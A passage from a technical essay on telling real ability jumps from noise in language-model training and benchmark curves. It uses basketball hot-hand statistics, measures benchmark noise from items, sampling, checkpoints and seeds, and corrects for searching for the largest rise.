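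The bias remains when the model is improving. Miller and Sanjurjo point out that their proof also covers a success rate that changes from trial to trial. The measured rate is still too low on average, compared with the true rates on the trials the method selects.

With many items, pooling all the results before calculating a percentage avoids the bias, as it did in basketball. But this works only if every item has the same pass rate, which is almost never true of test items.

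### Pooling easy and hard items

Suppose that half the items in a test are easy, with a pass rate of .9 at every checkpoint, and half are hard, with a pass rate of .1. The average pass rate is .5. Again, no result has any influence on the next one. The pooled rate of passes after passes is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2}{0.5} = 0.82.$$

The pooled pass rate after a fail is only .18. The results look very persistent, but all the persistence comes from pooling easy and hard items. Nine out of ten passes come from easy items, so a pass is mostly evidence that the item is easy.

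Wardrop, in *Simpson's Paradox and the Hot Hand in Basketball* (1995), found the same pattern in pairs of free throws by the Boston Celtics. Simpson's paradox is the name for a pattern that holds within every group and reverses when the groups are combined. Here are the success rates on the second shot for two of the players:

| Player | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Larry Bird | 88.1% | 90.6% |
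| Rick Robey | 59.3% | 61.2% |
| Both together | 81.1% | 72.9% |

Each man shot slightly better after a miss, but when their shots are combined, they seem to have shot much better after a hit. This is because Bird, by far the better shooter, took 76% of the shots that followed a hit but only 40% of those that followed a miss.

Together, the nine regular players made 78.9% of their shots after a hit and 74.3% after a miss, a statistically significant difference. But five of the nine shot better after a miss. Wardrop suggests that this explains some of the belief in the hot hand, because fans can't remember separate figures for thousands of players. They remember one combined table, which does show a higher rate after a hit.

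AI developers can store the result for every item, so they can use the permutation test that Ritzwoller and Romano describe for groups of basketball players. They would shuffle each item's passes and fails separately. Every item then keeps its own pass rate, so the mixture of easy and hard items cannot create false persistence. As in basketball, the test needs no separate correction for streak selection bias.

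### Rises are not coin flips

Some developers instead count how often the whole test's score rises. If the true score is flat and the noise at each checkpoint is independent, the chance of a fourth rise after three in a row is only 20%. Treating each rise or fall as a coin flip would wrongly give 50%.

This happens because each change shares a score with the next one. A rise usually means that the latest score was lucky, so the next score is less likely to be higher.

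To get the exact figure, consider $k$ rises in a row, which involve $k+1$ scores in increasing order. One more rise requires $k+2$ scores in increasing order. When the scores are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, every ordering is equally likely, as Romano and Tirlea (2024), in *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend*, note. There are $(k+2)!$ orderings of $k+2$ scores, and only one of them is increasing all the way. The chance of another rise is therefore

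$$P(\text{another rise} \mid k \text{ rises}) = \frac{1/(k+2)!}{1/(k+1)!} = \frac{1}{k+2}.$$

The same result follows without factorials. The new score continues the run only if it is the highest of the $k+2$ scores. Its rank is independent of the order of the earlier scores, so it has one chance in $k+2$ of being the highest.

| Rises in a row | Chance of such a run if rises were coin flips | Actual chance for independent noise | Chance of one more rise |
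|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 25% | 17% | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 4.2% | 20% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0.8% | 17% |

Treating rises as coin flips causes two opposite mistakes. It makes ordinary noise seem to reverse too often, because under flat, independent noise a rise follows another rise only a third of the time. It also makes a real climb seem less unusual than it is. Four rises in a row from a given starting point would have a 6% chance if rises were coin flips, but the chance under flat, independent noise is below 1%.

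The 1/(k+2) rule has limits. Short tests often produce tied scores, which make strict rises less common. The rule also fails if the noise accumulates. When each score equals the previous one plus a fresh random change, with gains and losses equally likely, the next score is as likely to rise as to fall, however many rises came before. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so real noise may lie somewhere between independent and accumulating noise. Counting rises also ignores their size, which is a serious defect in a search for jumps.

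### Where the comparison with basketball breaks

The basketball tests assume that a steady player has a constant chance of scoring, but the success rate was not constant even for free throws. Wardrop found that eight of the nine Celtics made a larger share of their second shots than of their first, perhaps because the first served as practice. Bird, for example, improved from 84.3% to 88.5%. Whether a player made the first shot did not seem to affect the second.

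Training is meant to raise the success rate, and even a steady rise creates streaks. Suppose many identical items have a pass rate that rises evenly from .1 at the first of 20 checkpoints to .9 at the last. There is no jump, and each result is independent given the pass rate. Yet the pooled pass rate is about 63% after a pass and 42% after a fail, because most passes come late in training, when the next result is also likely to be a pass.

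A hot hand is also supposed to fade, whereas a model usually keeps an ability it has learned. Baherwani and colleagues assumed that once a model answered a prompt correctly, it would keep doing so at later checkpoints. This let them find the first correct checkpoint by repeatedly halving the search range instead of testing all 154. They report that the assumption held when they checked it. However, they counted an ability as acquired only if the final checkpoint had it, so their sample excludes any ability that appeared and was then lost for good.

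Memorised facts are less stable. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked email addresses that researchers could extract from models during training. Some addresses stopped being extractable at later checkpoints and then became extractable again, partly because later training data contained overlapping text. The average score before and after a suspected jump is a better statistic than the success rate after a streak for most abilities, but for memorised material the developer has to follow the whole curve.

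The third difference is that the developer can retest a saved checkpoint. Retesting on new items removes chance effects from the original questions and the model's answers, but not chance variation in the checkpoint itself, because the weights stay the same. A second test can therefore confirm that two checkpoints differ, but the developer has to test neighbouring checkpoints to see whether the gain lasted and other training runs to see whether the recipe produces it.

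### A null hypothesis for a rising curve

Permutation tests worked well for the Cornell players because shuffling removes streaks without changing a steady player's success rate. Shuffling a training curve also removes its upward trend, so the test compares the real curve with that of a model that never learns.

Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints, each scoring exactly one point higher than the last, and compares the average of the last five with the average of the first five. Of the 252 ways to divide the ten scores into two groups of five, only the actual split gives a difference that large, so the p-value is about .004. The test correctly detects improvement, but the curve contains no jump.

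A different statistic can fail in the opposite direction and miss an obvious jump. Suppose models of five sizes score 10, 11, 10, 12 and 70, and the developer tests the largest rise between neighbours, which is 58 points. If we shuffle the scores at random, the 70 has a four in five chance of following another score, and the rise to it is then always at least 58 points. The p-value is therefore .8, even though the original jump is about as sharp as a jump can be.

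Shuffling can mislead even when there is no trend, because it assumes that the noise at one checkpoint is unrelated to the noise at the next. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) warns that the false-alarm rate can be "shockingly different from the nominal level" when the test ignores dependence between observations. Romano and Tirlea show that a standard trend test, which compares every score with every later one, has this problem. They correct it by dividing the test statistic by an estimate of its variability that allows for dependence. But the corrected test still only detects whether a trend exists, and in training one nearly always does.

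The right null hypothesis for a jump is steady learning plus noise:

$$y_t = f(t) + e_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the score at training step $t$, $f$ is a smooth curve and $e_t$ is the noise. The claim that the run contains a lasting step of $\Delta$ points at step $\tau$ adds $\Delta$ to every score from $\tau$ onwards. To test it, the developer fits the smooth curve, adds simulated noise to it thousands of times, and calculates the chosen statistic for each simulated curve. The p-value is the share of simulated curves with a jump at least as large as the real one.

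A smooth curve that is too flexible will follow the jump and hide it, while one that is too stiff will create false jumps. Suppose nine checkpoints score 25, 26, 29, 37, 50, 63, 71, 74 and 75, which form a smooth S-shape. The best straight line rises by 7.6 points per checkpoint, but the two middle steps each rise by 13. A developer who subtracted the line would find more than 5 unexplained points in each of those steps. Since slow starts and late plateaus are common in training, an S-shaped curve is usually a safer null than a line. It also helps to try a few reasonable curves, because a jump that shows up against only one of them is weak evidence.

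The simulated noise must resemble the real noise in size and pattern. If errors at neighbouring checkpoints tend to go in the same direction, the developer can resample the differences between the scores and the fitted curve in blocks of several neighbouring checkpoints, which preserves the pattern within each block. The developer should leave the suspected jump out of the noise estimate, because a large jump would inflate the estimate and so be harder to detect.

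All of this requires a fairly long curve. An S-shaped curve has at least three adjustable numbers, even with its floor fixed at the guessing rate, so fitting one to five model sizes leaves almost no data for estimating the noise. With so few sizes, estimating the noise requires training several models at each size.

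## Measure how much scores move when nothing has changed

A simulated null curve is only as good as the noise added to it, so developers need to know how much scores vary without any lasting change in ability. The variation has four main sources, each with its own remedy:

| Source | How to measure it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited items | Standard error across items | More items, and testing both checkpoints on the same ones |
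| Random text generation | Several tests of one checkpoint | Several answers per item |
| Checkpoint noise | Scatter of nearby checkpoints around the trend | Averaging checkpoints |
| Seed variation | Several training runs with one recipe | More runs |

If the sources are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard errors) add. The largest source then dominates the total, so developers gain little by reducing the others.

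### Limited items

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items in a test as a random draw from an unlimited pool of similar questions. If the items are independent and marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ items is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A score of 50% on 1,000 items has a standard error of 1.6 points and a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) of about ±3 points. With 100 items, the interval is about ±10 points.

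Repeating a test on the same questions can't reveal the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that an evaluation curve can't reveal it either, because every checkpoint is tested on the same questions. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and never change their answers. Repeated tests would show no variation, but a different draw of 100 questions would typically move either score by about 5 points.

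### Two checkpoints on the same items

Testing both checkpoints on the same items removes much of this noise, because items that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about the difference. Count an item as +1 if it is newly right, −1 if it is newly wrong and 0 if its result did not change. The gain is the average of these numbers, and its standard error comes from their spread. For $b$ newly right and $c$ newly wrong items out of $n$,

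$$\text{gain} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose that between two checkpoints, 50 of 1,000 items become right and 20 become wrong. The gain is 3.0 points and the standard error is $\sqrt{69.1}/1000$, or about 0.83 points, so the gain is 3.6 standard errors. By an exact calculation, if each of the 70 changed items were equally likely to change in either direction, they would split at least this unevenly only about 0.04% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation.

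A developer who had only the two overall scores, say 50% and 53%, would have to treat them as results from separate tests. The standard error of the difference would then be 2.2 points, so the same 3-point gain could easily be noise.

The number of items whose results changed matters as well as the net gain. If 250 items on a 1,000-item test went from wrong to right and 220 went from right to wrong, the score would rise by 3.0 points, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Developers should therefore save the result for every item.

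### Related items and short tests

These formulas treat items as independent, but many tests ask several questions about one passage or translate one problem into several languages. A model that misreads the passage may get all its questions wrong. Miller's remedy is to treat each group, or cluster, as the unit. If $d_i$ is the change on item $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average change, the clustered standard error is

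$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clusters}} \Big(\sum_{i \text{ in cluster}} (d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

Suppose the 1,000 items were five questions on each of 200 passages, and the model went from all wrong to all right on ten passages and from all right to all wrong on four. There would still be 50 newly right answers and 20 newly wrong ones, but the standard error would rise from 0.83 to 1.9 points, making the 3-point gain only 1.6 standard errors.

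The effect of clustering varies widely between real tests. When Miller scored Anthropic models on DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, accounting for clustering tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it added only about 10%.

The usual interval is a poor approximation on short tests because it relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results roughly follow a normal distribution. For example, a model that gets 20 out of 20 has an estimated standard error of zero, as if its true success rate were certainly 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known success rates. They found that with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Intervals for paired comparisons and clustered items were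 also too narrow on small tests.

For a single score, they recommend the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from a range of possible success rates and updates it with the results. For 20 out of 20, both give a lower limit of about 84%. The normal approximation can also mislead when comparing two checkpoints. If 4 of 20 items become right and none become wrong, it gives a p-value of about .025. But if each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go in the same direction 12.5% of the time.

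### Random text generation

Language models usually pick each word, or piece of a word, at random from the likely candidates, so the same checkpoint can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Developers can measure this variation by testing one checkpoint several times. Wang recommends calculating the variance of each item's results and averaging over items, instead of comparing overall scores. In a simulation with 100 items and five attempts, the item-level estimate had about one five-hundredth of the variance of the estimate based on overall scores.

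Averaging several answers per item reduces the noise, but with diminishing returns. If the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Miller shows that averaging $K$ answers multiplies the variance of the score by

$$\frac{1+2/K}{3}.$$

Sampling four answers per item instead of one halves the variance. Sampling more can reduce it by at most two thirds in total, because the remaining third comes from the choice of items.

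*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports three tests of the same checkpoint on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 maths problems. With 32 answers per problem, the scores were 44.6%, 46.5% and 44.2%. A difference of a point or less therefore means little, even with 960 answers per test. Item noise, which comes from the choice of problems, is larger still. If the difficulty of the problems were evenly spread, a score based on 30 problems would have a standard error of about 5 points however many answers the model gave.

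For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, developers can remove generation noise entirely by using the probability the model gives to the correct option as the score. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely word, is not a good substitute, because it can increase the part of the variance that averaging can't remove. On a true-or-false test, the model would always get an item with a 60% success rate right and an item with a 40% success rate wrong. In Miller's example, where success rates are evenly spread, this triples that part of the variance.

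Wang found that in paired comparisons, generation noise is usually larger than item noise, so sampling more answers per item can greatly reduce the total noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he puts the standard error of a typical difference between two models at 6 points when each model answers each problem once and the scores are not paired. Pairing reduces it to 4 points, and pairing with many answers per problem reduces it to between 1 and 2.

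### Why more items don't remove checkpoint noise

Every training step changes the weights slightly, so neighbouring checkpoints answer some borderline items differently. One small change can affect many items at once, so the gains and losses may not cancel out even in a long test, where they largely would if each item changed independently.

On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, models usually swing between predicting the more common answer and the less common one, as *Olmo 3* (2025) reports in its account of the open language model of that name. Ten times as many questions would measure each swing more precisely but wouldn't reduce the swings.

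Heineman and colleagues saw the same limit when they varied the length of tests. Longer tests separated models better up to about 1,000 items, after which the gains often shrank. AutoBencher, a set of more than 30,000 machine-written questions, had more checkpoint noise than a 300-question sample of ARC Easy, a school science test.

To see what this means for a suspected jump, suppose checkpoint noise has a standard deviation of 1 point and the paired standard error from 1,000 items is 0.83. The difference between two checkpoints has a total standard error of

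$$\sqrt{0.83^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.64 \text{ points}.$$

The 3.0-point gain is now only 1.8 standard errors. Testing 10,000 items would reduce the total standard error only to 1.44 points, but averaging five checkpoints on each side would reduce it to about 1.04 points if their noise is independent.

Wang used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors with one checkpoint from each run, and 3.5 when he averaged each item's results over five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging reduces generation noise as well as checkpoint noise, because each checkpoint supplies a new answer to each item.

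Averaging doesn't make every effect consistent. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports 12 comparisons in which the researchers averaged over windows with different starting points. Training on artificial data first improved word-for-word recall in all 12, whichever window they used. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the direction of the effect reversed in five or six.

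Developers should remove the trend from the scores before estimating checkpoint noise. A score that rises steadily by 0.1 points per checkpoint has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points over 20 checkpoints, even with no noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own estimates, which count some steady improvement as variation within a run.

### What Heineman and colleagues found

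Measuring checkpoint noise takes little compute because one training run provides all the data. To test whether this noise also indicates how much scores vary between runs, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion parameters each. Ten differed in their random starting weights and ten in the order of their training data.

For each benchmark, the researchers compared four kinds of noise. The first two were the variation in scores across starting weights and across data orders, after averaging each run's last checkpoints to smooth out checkpoint noise. The third was the average change between successive checkpoints over a whole run, minus overall improvement. The fourth was the scatter of the last checkpoints, calculated as the standard deviation of their scores divided by the mean score.

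The scatter of scores across the last checkpoints predicted the other three kinds of noise well, with an $R^2$ of .82 for noise from starting weights, .86 for noise from data order and .95 for noise over the whole run (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). A benchmark that fluctuates near the end of training therefore tends to vary between runs too. But a high $R^2$ doesn't mean that two kinds of noise are equally large, so a developer can't simply substitute one for the other.

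ARC Challenge scores spanned 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints. If the noise was independent and normally distributed, its standard deviation was around 0.4 points, because 30 such values typically span about four standard deviations. The item standard error is much larger, at about 1.4 points for a model that gets 40% of the questions right. So even when scores barely change between checkpoints, there can be a lot of uncertainty about how the model would do on other science questions.

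Low noise does not make a benchmark useful if all models get nearly the same score. Heineman and colleagues therefore calculated a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{(\text{highest model score} - \text{lowest model score})/\text{mean score}}{\text{standard deviation of last checkpoints}/\text{their mean}}.$$

They tested whether the signal-to-noise ratio predicts how reliably small models can be used to choose training data for a large one, a common practice. Using models trained on 25 datasets, they measured how often small models ranked a pair of datasets in the same order as models with a billion parameters. Across benchmarks, the ratio had a correlation of .791 with the share of matching rankings. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated strongly with that share.

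Averaging the final checkpoints of both small and large models raised the share of correct decisions based on a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. For most of the individual benchmarks listed, that share changed by about a point or less, and for a few it fell slightly. Averaging also improved forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's score on 20 of the 30 tasks. The gains are modest but require no extra training.

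The Olmo 3 developers used the method to redesign their tests. They measured noise over the last 50 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B, an earlier model, and signal across ten outside models trained with similar amounts of compute. They then dropped BoolQ and replaced 1,000-item samples with full test sets where they could. A similar analysis of a later training stage led them to remove CruxEval, which tests whether models can predict what code does, from their average. They still report it separately because it measures an ability that the other tests don't measure.

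Larger models have checkpoint noise too. On ARC Challenge, Heineman and colleagues found that the standard deviation was 2.1% of the mean score for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.4% for one with 32 billion. Some tests are much noisier. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project on Portuguese language models, tracked the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3. On a 0-to-1 scale, its score changed between checkpoints by an average of 0.127 on ASSIN2 RTE, a test of recognizing whether one sentence implies another, but by only 0.021 on questions from the Brazilian bar exam.

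### When noise carries over to the next checkpoint

Averaging scores across checkpoints works best when the noise at each checkpoint is independent, but a chance swing may last for several checkpoints. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two training runs whose scores on a 19-item test varied between nearby checkpoints but never fell below 14. Each run had a stretch of checkpoints scoring 18 or 19. If noise carries over from one checkpoint to the next, such a stretch is weaker evidence of a lasting gain than it looks.

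Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $\rho_k$ the correlation between noise $k$ checkpoints apart. The average of $m$ checkpoints has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{m}\right)\rho_k\right].$$

If noise is independent between checkpoints, averaging five of them reduces its standard deviation to 45% of the original value. If the correlation is .5 between neighbours and halves with each further checkpoint, averaging five reduces the standard deviation only to 67%, slightly better than averaging two independent checkpoints. Saving checkpoints more often doesn't solve this, since closer checkpoints are likely to be more strongly correlated.

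To estimate the correlation between neighbours, the developer takes the smooth curve fitted for the null hypothesis, again leaves out the suspected jump, and calculates

$$r_1 = \frac{\sum_t e_t e_{t+1}}{\sum_t e_t^2},$$

where $e_t$ is the difference between the score and the curve at checkpoint $t$. In short series, this estimate has a downward bias closely related to the one that hid the hot hand. For independent noise around a flat average, its expected value over $n$ checkpoints is $-1/n$ instead of zero, and fitting a flexible curve usually makes the bias worse.

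Chance is an even bigger problem. With 20 checkpoints, $r_1$ is typically off by about 0.2, so a result near zero doesn't rule out a moderate correlation. The developer can use a longer stretch of training or combine estimates from several runs. If neither is possible, it is safer to repeat the analysis with a few plausible correlations and check whether the jump still stands out from the noise.

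A common shortcut is to take the standard deviation of the changes between neighbouring checkpoints and divide it by $\sqrt{2}$. This largely removes a gradual trend, but it also removes noise that neighbours share. If the noise in neighbouring checkpoints has a correlation of 0.5, the shortcut gives only 71% of the noise's true standard deviation.

Heineman and colleagues assumed that noise is independent across checkpoints when they calculated how many checkpoints a noise estimate needs. They also checked the answer on real data and concluded that 20 checkpoints usually put the estimate within 20% of the true value. This check overstated the estimate's accuracy because they drew the 20 from the same 30 checkpoints whose scatter they used as the true value. With 20 new, independent checkpoints and normally distributed noise, the estimate would be within 20% about 78% of the time, and correlated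 noise would make it less reliable.

Developers should also measure noise near the suspected jump where possible. Weight updates usually shrink toward the end of training, so scores may vary less between the last checkpoints than between those in the middle of the run.

### Differences between training runs

Measuring seed variation directly requires training the same model repeatedly with different seeds. Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights (*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, 2024). They concluded that the variation in scores between runs was generally well below the 95% confidence interval that reflects the limited number of test items.

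That comparison makes seed variation look smaller than it is, because it sets one standard deviation against 1.96 standard errors. Dividing their intervals by 1.96 puts both on the same scale:

| Benchmark | Items | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Standard error from limited items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
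| BIG-bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

Item noise is larger than seed variation on the three short tests but smaller on MMLU, the longest. These models were still close to guessing on MMLU. A guessing model may pick one option letter more often than the others, which would shift its answers to many items together. The seed variation figures also include some checkpoint noise, because Madaan and colleagues compared single checkpoints from each run.

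Public data on repeated runs of large models are scarce. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates seed variation from repeated runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. It describes these as apparently the only public set with multiple seeds and checkpoints, although the billion-parameter runs by Heineman and colleagues seem to be another.

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, costs much less to repeat. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models with 20 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They spent weeks trying to explain differences between recipes, then retrained with one recipe, changing only the random seed. Three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 items. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured.

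Much of the low score came from logic questions, where accuracy fell from about 55% to 36%. The researchers found that a new seed could make a model answer "unknown" to many statements there that it had previously called true. Like the swings on BoolQ, this change affects many items at once, so a longer test would not have averaged it out.

Other recipes are much more stable. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* reports a variation of 0.3 points over three training runs of its main method. Developers therefore can't use a figure for seed variation from a different recipe, and a few runs of their own give only a rough estimate. The three Greek runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval for the true value is about 2 to 28 points, even assuming that scores are normally distributed across seeds. The one very low score makes that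 assumption doubtful.

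## Correct for having searched for the largest rise

Once developers know how noisy the scores are, they can compare a suspected jump with that noise. But they usually noticed the jump because it was the largest rise on the curve, and the largest of many random changes is much bigger than a typical one. This search effect exaggerates both the jump's size and its statistical significance.

Picking the largest rise makes noise look like progress, so evaluators might report an ability the model never gained or greatly overstate a real gain. Streak selection bias also comes from selecting data, but it needs a separate correction because it makes a model's results look less persistent than they are. Evaluators might then wrongly conclude that the model keeps losing what it has learned.

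### How large a rise noise can produce

Suppose a model's true score is flat over 30 checkpoints, and each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two neighbouring scores has a standard deviation of $1.5\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.1 points. The curve has 29 such steps. For $m$ independent steps, the expected size of the largest, in standard deviations, is

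$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, m\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability of a value below $x$. This gives 2.03 for 29 steps and 3.08 for the 580 steps of 20 such curves. In points:

| Search | Steps | Expected largest rise | Rise that noise exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step chosen in advance | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Any step on one curve | 29 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
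| Any step on 20 curves | 580 | 6.5 | 8.0 |

A developer who used the 3.5-point threshold for every step would find at least one "significant" rise on more than three quarters of flat curves. The right threshold for one curve is 6.2 points, but passing it doesn't make the measured size of a rise accurate. For example, a real 3-point step can pass only if noise more than doubles its measured size.

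The calculation treats the steps as independent, but neighbouring steps share a checkpoint, which gives them a correlation of −0.5. Allowing for this raises the expected largest rise on one curve by less than 0.1 points. Dependence between the 20 tests matters more, because they all use the same checkpoints. If the scores on all 20 always moved together, the expected largest rise would again be about 4.3 points, so 6.5 points is close to an upper limit.

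The figures scale with the noise. The ARC Challenge scores from Heineman and colleagues have roughly 0.4 points of checkpoint noise, so the largest of 29 steps would be about 1.2 points by chance alone.

On a flat curve, the largest rise usually connects a score that is low by chance to one that is high by chance, so the next score is likely to fall by about half the rise. A developer who mistakes the rise for learning may then mistake the fall for forgetting, even though the model's ability hasn't changed.

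### Stricter thresholds

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. With 29 steps and a 5% rate, a step needs a p-value below .05/29, or about .0017. This works no matter how the comparisons depend on each other, but it is too strict when they are strongly correlated.

Zbyněk Šidák's version uses the threshold $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/m}$ for $m$ comparisons and a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$. It is exact when the comparisons are independent and slightly more lenient than Bonferroni's. For the 26 Cornell players, the threshold is about .002, which Shooter 109 passed.

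A step-down procedure is useful when several tests seem to show jumps. The developer sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with the threshold for all $m$ tests. If it is below that threshold, the developer compares the next with the looser threshold for $m-1$ tests, and so on until one fails. Suppose the three smallest p-values from 20 tests are .0010, .0026 and .0040, each already corrected for the search within its own curve. The first is below the Šidák threshold for 20 tests, .00256. The second is above .00256 but passes because it is below the threshold for 19 tests, .00270. The third is above the threshold for 18 tests, .00285, so the procedure stops.

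The developer has to decide what counts as a comparison before seeing the results. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, compared how well a protein-structure model represents four groups of proteins. One group stood out, but they corrected for all 18 comparisons they had planned. They point out that correcting only for the comparisons with that group would have been another form of selection.

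These corrections don't correct for a wrong noise estimate. If the developer in the example estimated the noise at 1.0 points when it was actually 1.5, the corrected threshold would be about 4.1 points, and more than half of flat curves would contain a rise larger than that.

### Repeat the whole search on simulated curves

Simulated null curves can replace these formulas if the developer runs exactly the same search on them, with the same tests, window lengths and definition of a jump, and records the largest result. After $B$ repetitions, the p-value is

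$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of simulated maxima at least as large as the real one}}{B+1}.$$

This corrects for every part of the search that the simulation repeats. To preserve the correlation between tests, the developer can resample the errors on all 20 tests together, checkpoint by checkpoint. Adding a test that closely tracks the others then raises the threshold only slightly, whereas Bonferroni corrects for every test in full. The method also needs fewer simulations. With $B$ simulated curves, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so a Bonferroni correction for 580 steps at the 5% level needs at least 11,599 curves, while a couple of thousand maxima are usually enough.

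Correlation between neighbouring checkpoints also affects the threshold. Suppose again that it is .5 and halves with each further checkpoint. The standard deviation of a one-step difference then falls from 2.1 to 1.5 points, so a threshold that assumes independence is too strict. But if the developer compares the average of five checkpoints with the average of the next five, the standard deviation rises from 0.95 to 1.29 points, and a threshold that assumes independence is too lenient.

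Rahimimovassagh and colleagues measured how badly this can distort rules about persistence. Their curves run across the 48 layers of a model instead of across checkpoints, but neighbouring layers also have correlated scores. They looked for the first layer at which a simple classifier could read certain information from the model's internal activity. For the null curves, they shuffled the classifier's labels, using the same shuffle at every layer, which preserved the correlation. They set each layer's threshold so that null scores would exceed it about 5% of the time.

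| Rule | False alarms on their null curves | False alarms if layers were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One layer above the threshold | about 70% | 91% |
| Three in a row | 12–17% | about 0.5% |
| Five in a row | 4–7% | far below 0.1% |

I calculated the last column from the 5% rate. Correlation makes isolated high scores a little less common and runs of them far more common. In a simulation with a correlation of .9 between neighbours, the three-in-a-row rule placed the start of a weak signal at stage 1, when it began at stage 20. The five-in-a-row rule found the right stage, but the required run length depends on the correlation in the curve.

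### Tests for a change at an unknown point

A rise may take several checkpoints, so the largest single step can miss it. Change-point tests compare one fit to the whole series with separate fits before and after a boundary. Let $\text{RSS}_0$ be the sum of squared errors around a single line through $n$ points, and $\text{RSS}_1(\tau)$ the total around two lines that meet or break at boundary $\tau$. The usual statistic for two unconnected lines is

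$$F(\tau) = \frac{(\text{RSS}_0-\text{RSS}_1(\tau))/2}{\text{RSS}_1(\tau)/(n-4)}.$$

Standard tables give the p-value for a boundary chosen in advance. They don't apply if the analyst tries every boundary and keeps the largest $F$, called sup-F. A likelihood-ratio scan compares how probable the data are under the two fits. If the noise is normal and its size is unknown, the scan chooses the same boundary as sup-F and needs the same correction.

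Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) show in *TasteVal* how much correcting for the search can change a p-value. Their benchmark measures how well AI models choose experiments. They tested for a change in the rate of progress across 17 models at every release date with at least three models on each side, then repeated the scan on 3,000 simulated series with no change in rate. For the quality of the models' final results, the largest $F$ was 7.2. With normal errors, that would give a p-value of about .008 at a date chosen in advance. After correction for the scan, the p-value was .12.

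For their other measure, the computing a model needed to match a given result, sup-F was 26.5 (p < .001), with the break in December 2025. The doubling time fell from 14 months to 3. But their null hypothesis was a straight line with independent errors. A smoothly accelerating curve could also produce a large $F$, so the result is strong evidence against constant growth but weaker evidence for a sudden change in that month. When they resampled tasks and runs, the break fell on the same date only 48% of the time.

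Many change-point methods test for a shift in the average and assume the curve is flat between shifts. Like a simple permutation test, they will flag a steadily rising curve that has no jump. To avoid this, the test should compare two fits that include the same kind of smooth trend, only one of which adds a step.

Penalised segmentation, the approach behind PELT, allows several boundaries. It minimises

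$$\text{squared error within stretches} + \beta \times \text{number of boundaries},$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty. PELT doesn't provide a p-value, but the developer can raise $\beta$ until only 5% of simulated null curves contain a boundary. A penalty designed for independent noise will often split correlated noise into several false stretches.

### The nulls in recent studies

Some methods find a change point in any curve. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* applied one such method, CUSUM, to each of 67 categories of grammar, choosing the boundary with the largest difference between the averages before and after it. There is always a largest difference, so every category gets a change point.

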